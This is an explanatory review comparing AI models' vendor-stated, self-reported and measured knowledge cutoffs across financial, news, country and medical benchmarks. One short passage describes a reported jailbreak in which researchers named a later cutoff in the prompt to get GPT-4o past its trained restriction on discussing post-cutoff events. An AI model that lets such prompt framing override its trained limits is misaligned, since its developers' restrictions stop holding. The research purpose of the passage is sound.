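The boundary is the first month at the low level, so a model that knew every fact up to 30 April and none from May onwards would have a boundary of May. A boundary one month after the vendor's date therefore matches that date exactly, and Astra's is only a month later than that. Li and colleagues also report that OpenAI collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026, so a little knowledge of May would not be surprising.

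By the same reasoning, the exact matches for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 are slightly less favorable than they look, because each model's accuracy had already reached its low level in its stated cutoff month. This may not be a real discrepancy, since the resampled dates for both models include later months.

Sol's boundary is four months after OpenAI's date, and Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's dates are conservative. The evidence is weaker for Sol than for Astra. Sol was released in July, and June was the latest boundary the procedure allowed for it. Only 38.5 per cent of the resampled runs gave a date within a month of June. On the English questions alone, the boundary was March 2026, as expected if Sol's knowledge ended in February.

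For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured boundary is February 2025, and resampling gives dates from July 2024 to April 2025. The boundary matches the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge rather than the later date it gives for the end of the training data. The reliable knowledge date therefore seems the better guide to what the model can answer, at least about finance.

### Different dates for different topics

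The same model can have a different boundary for each of FinCutBench's four topics.

| Model | Economy and policy | Industries | Market movements | Single assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | July 2026* | June 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026* | March 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | No decline found | No decline found | No decline found |
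| Claude Haiku 5.5 | August 2026* | June 2026 | March 2026 | No decline found |

\* At least one of the two fitted curves gave the latest date that the procedure allowed.

Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary is March 2026 for market movements and August 2026, five months later, for the economy and policy. The true gap could be larger, because the question bank ended in September and the procedure could not place a boundary later than August. One plausible reason for the gap is that many articles report an interest-rate decision, while few mention the day a share index reached its low for the month.

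A result of "no decline found" is possible even when a model's knowledge stops before the end of the window. The model may have known too little about the topic for a drop to show, or its knowledge may have ended before the window began. Google's documentation makes the second explanation plausible for Gemini. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that in some domains, which it does not name, users may find that "the model's knowledge is limited to January 2025". Li and colleagues tested this model on questions dated September 2025 to September 2026, so they would have seen no decline on any topic where its knowledge stopped in January 2025. The boundary for economy and policy, the only topic with one, is March 2026, the same as Google's general cutoff.

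The warning appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, but the corresponding passage in the earlier *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gives only a date, March 2026. Someone who relied on the earlier card would have had no reason to expect the recency of the model's knowledge to differ by 14 months between subjects.

A boundary measured on one set of financial facts may not apply to another. Li and colleagues asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. Sol came close to the true figure for 87 per cent of results published before its decline began and for 31 per cent of those published after its boundary. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate fell from 40 to 30 per cent, but an older model that could not have seen either set of results also fell by ten points, from 14 to 4 per cent. The boundary of June 2026 therefore marks a real loss of earnings knowledge for Sol, but there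 is no sign of one for Haiku 5.5.

### Countries and languages

The English and Chinese halves of FinCutBench also give different dates. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate in English, and its boundary is two months later for the English questions than for the Chinese ones. Sol was also more accurate in English, with 64 per cent right against 54 in Chinese, but its boundary is three months later for the Chinese questions. A model can evidently know more about one market and have more recent knowledge of another. The questions about each market are in that market's language, so the results cannot separate the effect of language from that of country.

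*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of countries, measures how much models know but does not estimate a cutoff for each country. It has over 23,000 questions and answers about events from 2015 to April 2025, covering 22 countries and a separate category for world events. The events come from Wikipedia's yearly summaries, and a language model wrote the questions from the news sources cited there. Nine models answered the questions. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points.

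Recency does not explain most of this. All nine models have cutoffs in 2023 or later, yet nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points on events before 2023. Accuracy on these events was higher for richer countries, and its rank correlation with gross domestic product was 0.73. However, some countries have very few questions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has only 31 distinct questions from before 2023, so its score is uncertain.

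These gaps complicate comparisons of cutoffs between countries. If a model correctly answers most questions about US events but few about Congolese ones, its accuracy on the Congolese questions has much less room to fall after its training data ends. A changepoint method could then miss the drop or misdate it, even if the data for both countries stopped on the same day.

Almeida and colleagues also translated the questions into the main local languages. Average accuracy changed by less than 3 per cent for 10 of the 16 countries where they could compare the two versions, but it fell sharply in Amharic for Ethiopia and in Tok Pisin for Papua New Guinea. Both versions covered the same facts, so in these cases a model failed to give answers in one language that it could give in another.

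### Medical guidelines

In medicine, accuracy may not drop sharply enough to show when a model's knowledge ends. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' published cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are better represented in the training data because more papers have cited them.

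This explanation is reasonable, but there are others. The questions cover guidelines from 2008 to 2026, about 38 per year on average, so a sharp drop in any one year could be hard to see. Medical societies also tend to change a guideline after new trial results come out, so a model trained on reports of those trials may be able to choose the new recommendation even if the guideline appeared after its training data ended. News events can rarely be anticipated this way, and both LLMLagBench and FinCutBench try to exclude questions about those that can.

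### Three dates for Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the method can matter for a single model.

| Source of the date | Version tested | Material | Date | Months before Meta's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published cutoff | – | – | December 2023 | 0 |
| LLMLagBench questions | Instruct | English-language news | March 2023 | 9 |
| Lowest perplexity | Base | Wikipedia pages | May 2019 | 55 |

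The two methods measure different things, and the studies also tested different versions of the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the base model, while Pęzik and colleagues used the post-trained Instruct version. The difference in versions probably does not explain the 46-month gap between their results. Post-training may have taught the Instruct version to refuse questions about recent events, but that would make its measured date earlier and so closer to the perplexity date.

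The nine-month gap between Meta's published cutoff and the question-based date may also be due more to the model's size than to its data. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same published cutoff, but its answers did not get sharply worse until September 2023. The smaller model averaged only 0.56 points even before its drop, compared with 1.44 for the larger one, so its training data may have covered many events from mid-2023 that it could not recall.

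Researchers use the term "effective cutoff" in different ways. Cheng and colleagues use it for the date of the version of a source that the model matches best, whereas *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "effective training cutoff" for the latest date represented anywhere in the training data, which for Llama 3.1 8B should be close to the December 2023 cutoff Meta states. Unless a writer gives the method and topic, the phrase could refer to any date from 2019 to 2023 for this one model. It would be more useful to say that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, when allowed to decline, is much worse at answering questions about English-language news from late March 2023 onward than about earlier news.

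## What models say when asked for their training cutoff

Most of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested gave a training cutoff earlier than the date when their answers to news questions got worse. A smaller group gave a date that was too late, and a few were right. The table shows ten of the 35 models. The detected date is the date of the last drop in the model's score, and the gap is the self-reported date minus the detected date.

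| Model | Vendor-stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Detected date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021, or "2023" | June 2024 | −33, or −17 to −6 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | September 2023 | −23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 | −18 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 | −15 |
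| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None published | September 2023 | July 2024 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | +3 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | March 2024 | +5 |

Pęzik and colleagues list Grok-4's self-reported cutoff as October 2023 in their table but as November 2023 in their discussion of the model. Its score also dropped twice, in November 2024 and January 2025, so the gap ranges from −12 to −15 months depending on the dates used.

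### How many models are early and how many are late

For models with more than one drop in score, the result depends heavily on which drop is chosen. The next table shows the counts for all 35 models both ways, where a difference of one month counts as agreement.

| Self-reported cutoff | Compared with the last drop | Compared with the first drop |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 20 | 12 |
| Within one month | 5 | 4 |
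| Too late | 8 | 18 |
| Cannot be classified | 2 | 1 |

Models more often state a cutoff after the first drop than before it. The last drop is a better reference point, because many first drops fall in the same two weeks of February 2023, whoever made the model, and because Claude Sonnet 4 still answered accurately about later events when it answered at all. If the first drop does mark the end of a model's main training data, however, then models usually overstate how recent their knowledge is.

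The stated dates that were too early were also further off than those that were too late. At least ten models named a date a year or more before their last drop, while no model named one more than nine months after it. The two models that were nine months late, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, are small and scored poorly even on older events, so their measured dates may be too early.

None of the 23 models with a published cutoff named a date later than the vendor's. Six named the same month, two named the month before, and 15 named a date at least three months earlier. All four Llama models gave Meta's date, so their answers count as late only because the measured date is earlier than Meta's.

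Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may be an exception. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2025 as Moonshot's cutoff date for the model, but *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a guide for search marketers, lists 31 December 2024 for the version released in July 2025. The guide's date is second-hand, taken from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, but it fits the measured date of January 2025 much better. If it is right, the cutoff in Kimi K2's answers is four months later than the end of its data.

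### Denying knowledge of later events

A model can answer questions about events after its stated cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff was September 2022, yet it averaged 1.62 out of 2 on questions about events up to September 2023. Grok-3's was October 2023, but its average of 1.61 held until December 2024, so a user would have been wrong to distrust its answers about most of 2024 based on its stated cutoff.

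GPT-4o's behaviour is more consistent with its stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues got it to discuss the November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping by naming a later cutoff in the prompt. They describe this as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's trained restrictions, and take the reply as a sign that the model's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff.

The timing gives their reading some support, since officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. But the wording of the reply is evidence against it. The reply stated that "there was a planned meeting" and only then that the two men had met on 15 November, as one might expect if the training data covered the plan and the model filled in the day. The test also lacks a control, such as claiming a cutoff of June 2024 and asking about events too recent to be in the model's training data. Confident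 answers to those questions would have shown that the added sentence was prompting guesses.

The example raises a doubt about GPT-4o's three matching dates, since training the model to name October 2023 and to refuse questions about later events could have produced both the self-report and the measured date. Paleka and colleagues advise researchers who test forecasting to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. They add that this may mean waiting until the release date, because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs.

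### Older text in the training data

A base model completing the sentence "My knowledge ends in" can normally draw only on the cutoff dates of earlier models, because its developer publishes the new model's cutoff after collecting the training data.

The training data as a whole also skews towards older text, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia pages, but this cannot fully explain the cutoffs that models state. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B best predicts pages from May 2019, yet the post-trained version gives December 2023 as its cutoff, so that answer must have come from something other than the bulk of the text.

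### Dates that belong to other models

The self-reported cutoffs in the table cluster on a few months. Five models gave September 2021, counting Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also gave another date. One of the five is GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which OpenAI publishes that same cutoff. The other three are OpenChat 3.5, from a small open project, and the two gpt-oss models, whose measured dates are about two years later.

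October 2023 is an even more common answer. It is the cutoff OpenAI states for GPT-4o, and five models from other developers also gave it: Grok-3, Grok-4, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Ministral 8B. Their knowledge ends at different times, with the last drops in their scores ranging from January 2023 for Ministral 8B to January 2025 for Grok-4. All five came out after GPT-4o, so their developers could have used text it produced.

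One likely route is supervised fine-tuning. If a developer's example answers include some written by another company's assistant, and a few of those mention a cutoff, the new model may learn to repeat it. Some models with similar knowledge state different cutoffs, which also suggests that later training affects the answer. Three DeepSeek models had their last drop in July 2024, but their stated cutoffs were September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 also had their last drop in July 2024, but their stated cutoffs were December 2023 and November 2024, respectively.

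This evidence doesn't show which documents were responsible. A model could equally have picked up the October 2023 date in pre-training, from web pages that quote GPT-4o. Pęzik and colleagues don't claim to know the source either. For gpt-oss-120b, they suggest that either the model was trained to give very cautious answers about the extent of its knowledge, or how it represents itself poorly matches its training data.

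With an open model, researchers could directly test whether fine-tuning examples affect the cutoff it states. Ai2 points out that public training data lets outsiders trace why a model's knowledge is out of date. It would also let them remove every fine-tuning example that states a cutoff, retrain the model and ask for its cutoff. Similar experiments have altered the years in fine-tuning data, but they test which year a model treats as current, not the cutoff it states.

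### Dates that developers train in

Developers can also teach a model its official cutoff date. This is the simplest explanation for why GPT-4o and the four Llama models give their vendors' exact months, since they are unlikely to have done so by chance. It would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B and 70B give the same date although their measured dates are six months apart. But the models may have copied the date from their input. Some developers of open models put a cutoff in the chat template, a file that formats conversations for the model. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, MiniMax does this for its M3 model.

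There is one small experiment on whether training a cutoff date into a model makes it withhold what it knows about later events. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on true facts from 2025, such as Mark Carney's victory in the Canadian election. The training text also explained what a knowledge cutoff is and stated that Qwen3's cutoff was October 2024. If the stated cutoff governed its answers, the model should have declined to discuss 2025 when answering as Qwen3.

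The group asked about the new facts under five different system prompts and counted how often the model refused because of its cutoff.

| System prompt | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Says that the model is Claude | 2% |
| Says that the model is Qwen3 | 5% |
| Long description of Qwen3 | 6% |
| Asks the model to role-play as Qwen3 | 17% |

The differences are in the expected direction but small. Before the training, the model refused 36 to 56 per cent of the time, so learning the facts had a much larger effect than learning that it should not know them. The role-play figure may only show that the model follows instructions, as the note acknowledges about prompts of this kind.

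The design has three other weaknesses. There was no comparison model that learned the facts without the statement about the cutoff, so its effect is hard to isolate. The long prompt also gave a different cutoff, 15 January 2025. And the group counted refusals but did not report which cutoff the model gave when asked. A developer that trains a model on many examples of refusing could well get a stronger effect.

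### Thin coverage of recent months

Events from the last months before a cutoff may also be poorly represented in the training data, because people keep writing about events for years. An election produces news reports that month, then analyses, court rulings, books and encyclopedia articles later. A developer who stops collecting text soon after the election gets only the news reports.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people write 100 documents about each month's events during that month and 10 more in every later month, and that a developer collects everything written up to the end of December 2024.

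| Month of the events | Documents from that month | Later documents | Total in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 100 | 350 | 450 |
| January 2023 | 100 | 230 | 330 |
| January 2024 | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| July 2024 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| December 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The training data has less than half as many documents about December 2024 as about January 2024, even though as much happened in December as in any other month. If the model needs 150 documents to learn a month's events well, its reliable knowledge ends in July, five months before its data does.

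Thin coverage could therefore explain why a measured date comes before a vendor's date. It less convincingly explains why a self-reported date comes before the measured date, because a shortage of documents should make the model's answers worse too. Grok-3's training data evidently covered 2024 well enough for it to answer questions about that year, yet it gave October 2023 as its cutoff. The model would also need some way to estimate how much of its training data concerned each month and to derive a date from that. Pęzik and colleagues did not test for this, and the idea remains a conjecture.

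### Wrong dates in the system prompt

Recent OpenAI models may get the wrong date from the company's own instructions. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, gives its cutoff as June 2024. A reply confirms this behavior and cites OpenAI's documentation, which lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025, 14 months later.

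dmarkin believes that OpenAI places a hidden system prompt before every request, including requests from developers who write their own, and that the wrong date is in it. The evidence is that the model said so when asked. This is a self-report as well, and models can invent the contents of a prompt. But OpenAI has confirmed adding a cutoff to prompts for GPT-4o mini because the model did not otherwise know where its knowledge ended. That is a developer's own warning about self-reports, and the October 2021 that Pęzik and colleagues got from GPT-4o mini, two years before its documented cutoff, suggests that the company had reason to worry.

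A model that gets its cutoff wrong may also fail to give facts it learned in training. According to dmarkin, GPT-5.4 would not "state reliably" facts from after June 2024. Another user in the thread reports getting news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, so the model seems to have learned at least some of these later facts.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has apparently also given June 2024, which is 18 months before the official cutoff of 1 December 2025 listed in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*. In a forum thread, *Stealth Model Swap*, a user who noticed this asked whether OpenAI had secretly replaced the model with an older one. Someone replied that a date in the system prompt was a more likely explanation. OpenAI may have failed to update an old line in the prompt, since June 2024 is also the cutoff of the gpt-oss models and, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, of GPT-4.1.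 Nobody in either thread shows the prompt.

One example shows directly that a prompt can change the cutoff date a model reports. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, its reply referred to "my last update in November 2023". Without that sentence in the prompt, it had said October. No researcher has changed any of the other possible causes and seen the stated date change too.

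### Different answers from the same model

A single self-report can also be misleading because the same model may give a different answer next time. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. If a model gives "2021" a probability of 0.4 and "2023" a probability of 0.6, for example, it will answer 2021 in about four out of ten conversations. This could explain why Pęzik and colleagues list both September 2021 and 2023 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They do not report how often they asked each model, so some of their other entries might also have been different on a second try.

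Users have noticed similar variation. In the forum thread *GPT-4o model says it's October 2023?*, a user reports that GPT-4o placed itself sometimes in 2021, sometimes in 2023 and once in March 2024. These answers concern the current date more than the cutoff, but the model seems to confuse the two: one reply reads "As of the latest information I have, it's October 2023." Another user speculates that OpenAI's use of past chats as training data may affect the answers. In *Qwen -Outdated database*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains that the knowledge of Qwen's chatbot stops at October 2023, although the chatbot sometimes gives December 2024 instead.

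These reports do not separate random variation from other causes. The users may have worded the question differently, and a company can change the system prompt or the model behind a chat service between two sessions. A proper test would ask a fixed version of a model the question in several wordings, many times each, with no date in the input, and report how often the model gave each date. For a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash, the result would be a range of signed gaps at least 16 months wide instead of a single gap.

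## What models claim to know, compared fact by fact with what they answer

A model's self-reported cutoff is a single date, so it cannot show whether the model is right about which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with FinDendro, a benchmark that asks a model for a financial fact and also whether it knows that fact. They built it for backtests, in which researchers have a model predict past prices or interest rates and compare the predictions with what happened. If the model already knows the outcomes, a backtest measures memory instead of forecasting skill. Some researchers try to guard against this by asking the model what it knows.

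### Four questions about each fact

FinDendro has 2,226 facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly figures such as inflation, unemployment and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 are about whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or did not change its target interest rate in a given month. Just over half of the facts date from 2021 or later, because current models' cutoffs fall in those years. The right answer is the figure first published, even if statisticians later revised it.

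Each fact appears in four questions. For inflation in June 2023 they are as follows.

| Question | What the model reads | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was US inflation in June 2023? | 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2%, 3.4% |
| Recall | Recall the value from memory, and select "I do not know" if you do not know it | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict US inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
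| Dated | Assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as you would on that date, then the Predict question | The same as for Predict |

The model gets each question separately, with the options in random order, and replies with one letter. It has to pick a value even when it says it does not know, so the refusals that complicate LLMLagBench cannot occur here.

The right answer is 3.0 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, published on 12 July 2023. The Bureau's figure for May was 4.0 per cent. A model that remembered only the May figure would pick the nearest option, 3.4 per cent, and be wrong. Qian and colleagues count a numerical fact towards a model's knowledge only if repeating the previous month's figure would give a wrong answer. This control removes 47 per cent of the numerical facts and leaves 1,007.

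They also control for the Federal Reserve's habit of doing nothing. "Unchanged" is correct in 78 per cent of months, so they calculate accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and average the three results. A model that always answers "unchanged" then gets one third. Together the controls leave 1,340 facts, and a model that guessed at random would score

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 = 0.27.

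### What the models answered and what they claimed

The table gives results for four large models and two small open ones from Alibaba's Qwen family. The value question measures accuracy, and the Recall question measures what the models claim to know.

| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Claims to know, all facts | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
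| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 was right about most of the facts it claimed not to know. The Qwen models erred in the opposite direction, claiming to know roughly 70 per cent of the facts but getting most of these wrong. Their accuracy was only about ten points above chance.

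A model's claim to know a fact still helps predict whether it will answer correctly. When GPT-5 claimed to know a fact, it was right 95 per cent of the time, 34 points more often than when it did not. Part of that difference arises because GPT-5 denied knowing almost every fact from after its training data ends and got most of them wrong. Among facts from the same period, the difference was 18 points for GPT-5, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's "I do not know" is fairly reliable, because its accuracy on those facts was only seven points above chance.

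### Different samples and lucky guesses

GPT-5's accuracy of 76 per cent and claim rate of 38 per cent are not directly comparable, because the accuracy covers only the 1,340 controlled facts and the claim rate covers all 2,226. Qian and colleagues do not give a claim rate for the controlled facts, but it can be calculated from their other results. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46 per cent of the 1,109 controlled facts dated up to the end of its measured knowledge, and of practically all of the 231 later ones. It therefore claimed to know about 600 of the 1,340, or 45 per cent. This rate is higher than the one for the full sample probably because Federal Reserve decisions make up a quarter of the controlled facts but only 15 per cent of all facts, and models claim to know them more readily than share prices.

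Accuracy also includes lucky guesses, whereas an honest model would not claim to know a fact that it had guessed. If a model guesses at random whenever it does not know, the share it knows is

(accuracy − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27).

For GPT-5 this gives (0.76 − 0.27) / 0.73, or 67 per cent. The next table applies both corrections to the four large models.

| Model | Correct | Known, without lucky guesses | Claims to know, controlled facts |
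|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

After the correction, only GPT-5 clearly underclaims, by 22 points instead of 38. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claim about as many facts as they know, while Llama 3.3 70B, whose claims looked nearly right before the correction, claims more than twice as many as it knows. The correction is crude, since a model with partial knowledge of a figure may rule out two of the options, but it casts doubt on Qian and colleagues' general conclusion that frontier models know more than they claim. Although DeepSeek-V3.2 claims about the right number of facts, it often claims the wrong ones, since it answers correctly on 48 per cent of the facts it claims not to know.

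The same caution applies to share prices, where the gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge is widest. GPT-5 picked the right price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 5 per cent of prices. The figures were 49 and 2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 33 and 0 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that knew no prices and always said so would have a gap of 25 points, because it would guess a quarter of them correctly. GPT-4o's gap of 33 points is therefore mostly due to chance, but GPT-5's gap of 54 points is far too large to be explained that way.

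Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 53 per cent of the monthly economic figures and got 32 per cent right. For these figures too, the other three large models mostly claimed to know fewer than they got right. Claims and accuracy were much closer for Federal Reserve decisions, with gaps between −16 and +4 points. A model may have good reason to be less sure of a share price, which is given to the cent, than of a decision with only three possible outcomes.

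### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimate two dates for each model. To find the knowledge boundary, which is an effective cutoff for these financial facts, they take the model's accuracy from 2015 to 2020, *B*, and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

threshold = 0.27 + ½ × (*B* − 0.27).

The knowledge boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the claim rate, the share of facts the model claims to know, stays above half its 2015–2020 level. For example, a model with 67 per cent accuracy and a 40 per cent claim rate in those years would have thresholds of 47 per cent for accuracy and 20 per cent for the claim rate.

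When a decline is gradual, this halfway rule gives an earlier date than the FinCutBench rule of Li and colleagues, four months earlier for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Model | Knowledge boundary | Claim boundary | Self-reported cutoff | Vendor-stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
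| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's two boundaries both match the cutoff date OpenAI states. But GPT-5 can be right about where its knowledge ends and still be wrong about whether it knows a particular fact from before that point. It said it did not know nearly half of the earlier facts, yet it got 75 per cent of those right, compared with 33 per cent of the facts after the boundary. If a researcher removed from a backtest every fact that GPT-5 claimed to know, GPT-5 would still know most of the facts that remained.

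The match does not show that GPT-5 can detect where its knowledge ends, because OpenAI may have trained it, as with GPT-4o, to disclaim anything after its official cutoff. Qian and colleagues suggest that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe is their cutoff, but the other three models do not fit this well. Llama 3.3 70B gives its cutoff as December 2023 but mostly stops claiming to know facts nine months before then. DeepSeek-V3.2 gives July 2024 but still claims to know facts from the last quarter of that year.

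Llama 3.3 70B has the largest mismatch, claiming to know facts dated up to seven quarters later than those it can answer accurately. It claimed to know 22 per cent of the facts dated after its knowledge boundary of mid-2021. That boundary applies to monthly financial figures, however, and is weak evidence of what the model knows about events. On LLMLagBench's news questions, its answers did not get sharply worse until the questions reached September 2023.

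In another financial test, *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found a later date for a related model, Llama 3.1 70B. Jia gave the model only a date and repeatedly asked which way the outcome went. The model became much less likely to offer an outcome exactly at Meta's stated cutoff, December 2023. But answering is closer to claiming knowledge than to having it, and the direction the model recalled was right for only 68 per cent of the earlier months, when guessing would get about half. Both studies suggest that Llama models keep offering financial facts up to a date near their official cutoff, whether or not those facts are accurate.

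### How firm the boundaries are

When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from one half to one third of the way up, the boundaries of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted by at most one calendar quarter. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B remained six or seven quarters. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so whether its knowledge and claims appear to agree depends on the threshold. Even lower thresholds gave unstable dates, because accuracy near chance can cross the threshold at random.

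The number of questions also limits the precision. From 2021 on, each quarter has about 30 controlled facts, so a two-quarter average rests on about 60. If the true accuracy is 40 per cent, that average has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. This matters less for GPT-5, which got 83 per cent of the dated questions right before its knowledge boundary and 39 per cent after, so a halfway line is 22 points from either level. Llama 3.3 70B got 51 and 29 per cent, so its line is only 11 points from either level, about the same as the margin of error. Llama's long gap is probably real, because it remained when the thresholds changed, but the exact quarters are less certain.

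No one has checked the procedure on a model whose knowledge ends at a known date, the way Cheng and colleagues could check the perplexity method on Pythia. Qian and colleagues tried with 11 small models that other groups had trained only on text from before a fixed year. These models scored between 25 and 30 per cent on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had too little knowledge of the figures for any boundary to show.

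### Recognising a value and knowing it

GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked $55.51, which is correct to the cent. It did the same with Chevron's price for January 2006 and the yen's exchange rate for February 2024. These answers may reflect approximate knowledge rather than hidden knowledge of the exact values, because the four options for each price are about one typical monthly change apart. A model that remembered only that Intel's shares cost about $55 that winter could pick the right option and still accurately say, "I do not know this value."

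The inflation question has the same weakness. All four options are well below May's 4.0 per cent, which shows that inflation fell sharply. A model that vaguely remembered inflation of about 3 per cent in the summer of 2023 would choose 3.0.

Other studies confirm that choosing the right answer is easier for models than producing it. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can represent the past, showed models their own wrong free-form answers next to the right ones. All of the reasoning models could reject their mistakes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on news questions was on average 11 points higher with answer options than without them, and GPT-4o mini's was 21 points higher. For GPT-5, the difference reached 32 points on questions in Arabic.

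Options can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. FinDendro has less of this problem, because the correct figure is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or either of the middle two. GPT-5's 33 per cent accuracy on disclaimed facts from after its boundary is a rough measure of how well it can do with clues and forecasting, so much of its 75 per cent accuracy before the boundary must come from training.

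GPT-5 therefore has information about many of the facts it claims not to know, though perhaps not in a form it could state unaided. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from asking models who wrote particular scientific papers. The models got nearly all the names wrong for rarely cited papers, but the researchers concluded from a multiple-choice version that the models mostly had the knowledge and failed to retrieve it. The difference between having information and being able to state it unaided matters a good deal for deciding whether GPT-5 misjudges itself, but hardly matters for a backtest, because a vague memory of a price can spoil a prediction as well as an exact one can.

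A version of FinDendro without answer options would help to settle this. Models can recall some economic figures without such options. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write down quarterly figures from memory. It came close to the true values for unemployment and inflation, especially after 1990, but missed many short-term swings in economic growth. If GPT-5 could write down the inflation figures it claims not to know, but not the share prices, its disclaimers would be wrong about inflation and largely right about share prices.

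### "I do not know" and "I am not certain"

A person who is 60 per cent sure of a figure would normally say that they do not know it, though their guess would be right six times out of ten. FinDendro does not specify how confident the model must be to select "I know this value". If GPT-5 selects it only when nearly certain, it will disclaim knowledge of many facts that it then gets right, even if it estimates its own accuracy correctly.

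There is evidence that models apply a threshold of this kind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities of its answers. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of them. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. The prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", so another prompt might well give a lower figure. They then altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which moved its abstention rate from 66.5 per cent to 7 per cent and showed that confidence affects whether the model abstains.

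Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions, too few for Kumaran and colleagues to analyse. This fits the excess of claims from Llama 3.3 70B in FinDendro. Both models may simply have a low confidence threshold for answering a question or claiming to know the answer.

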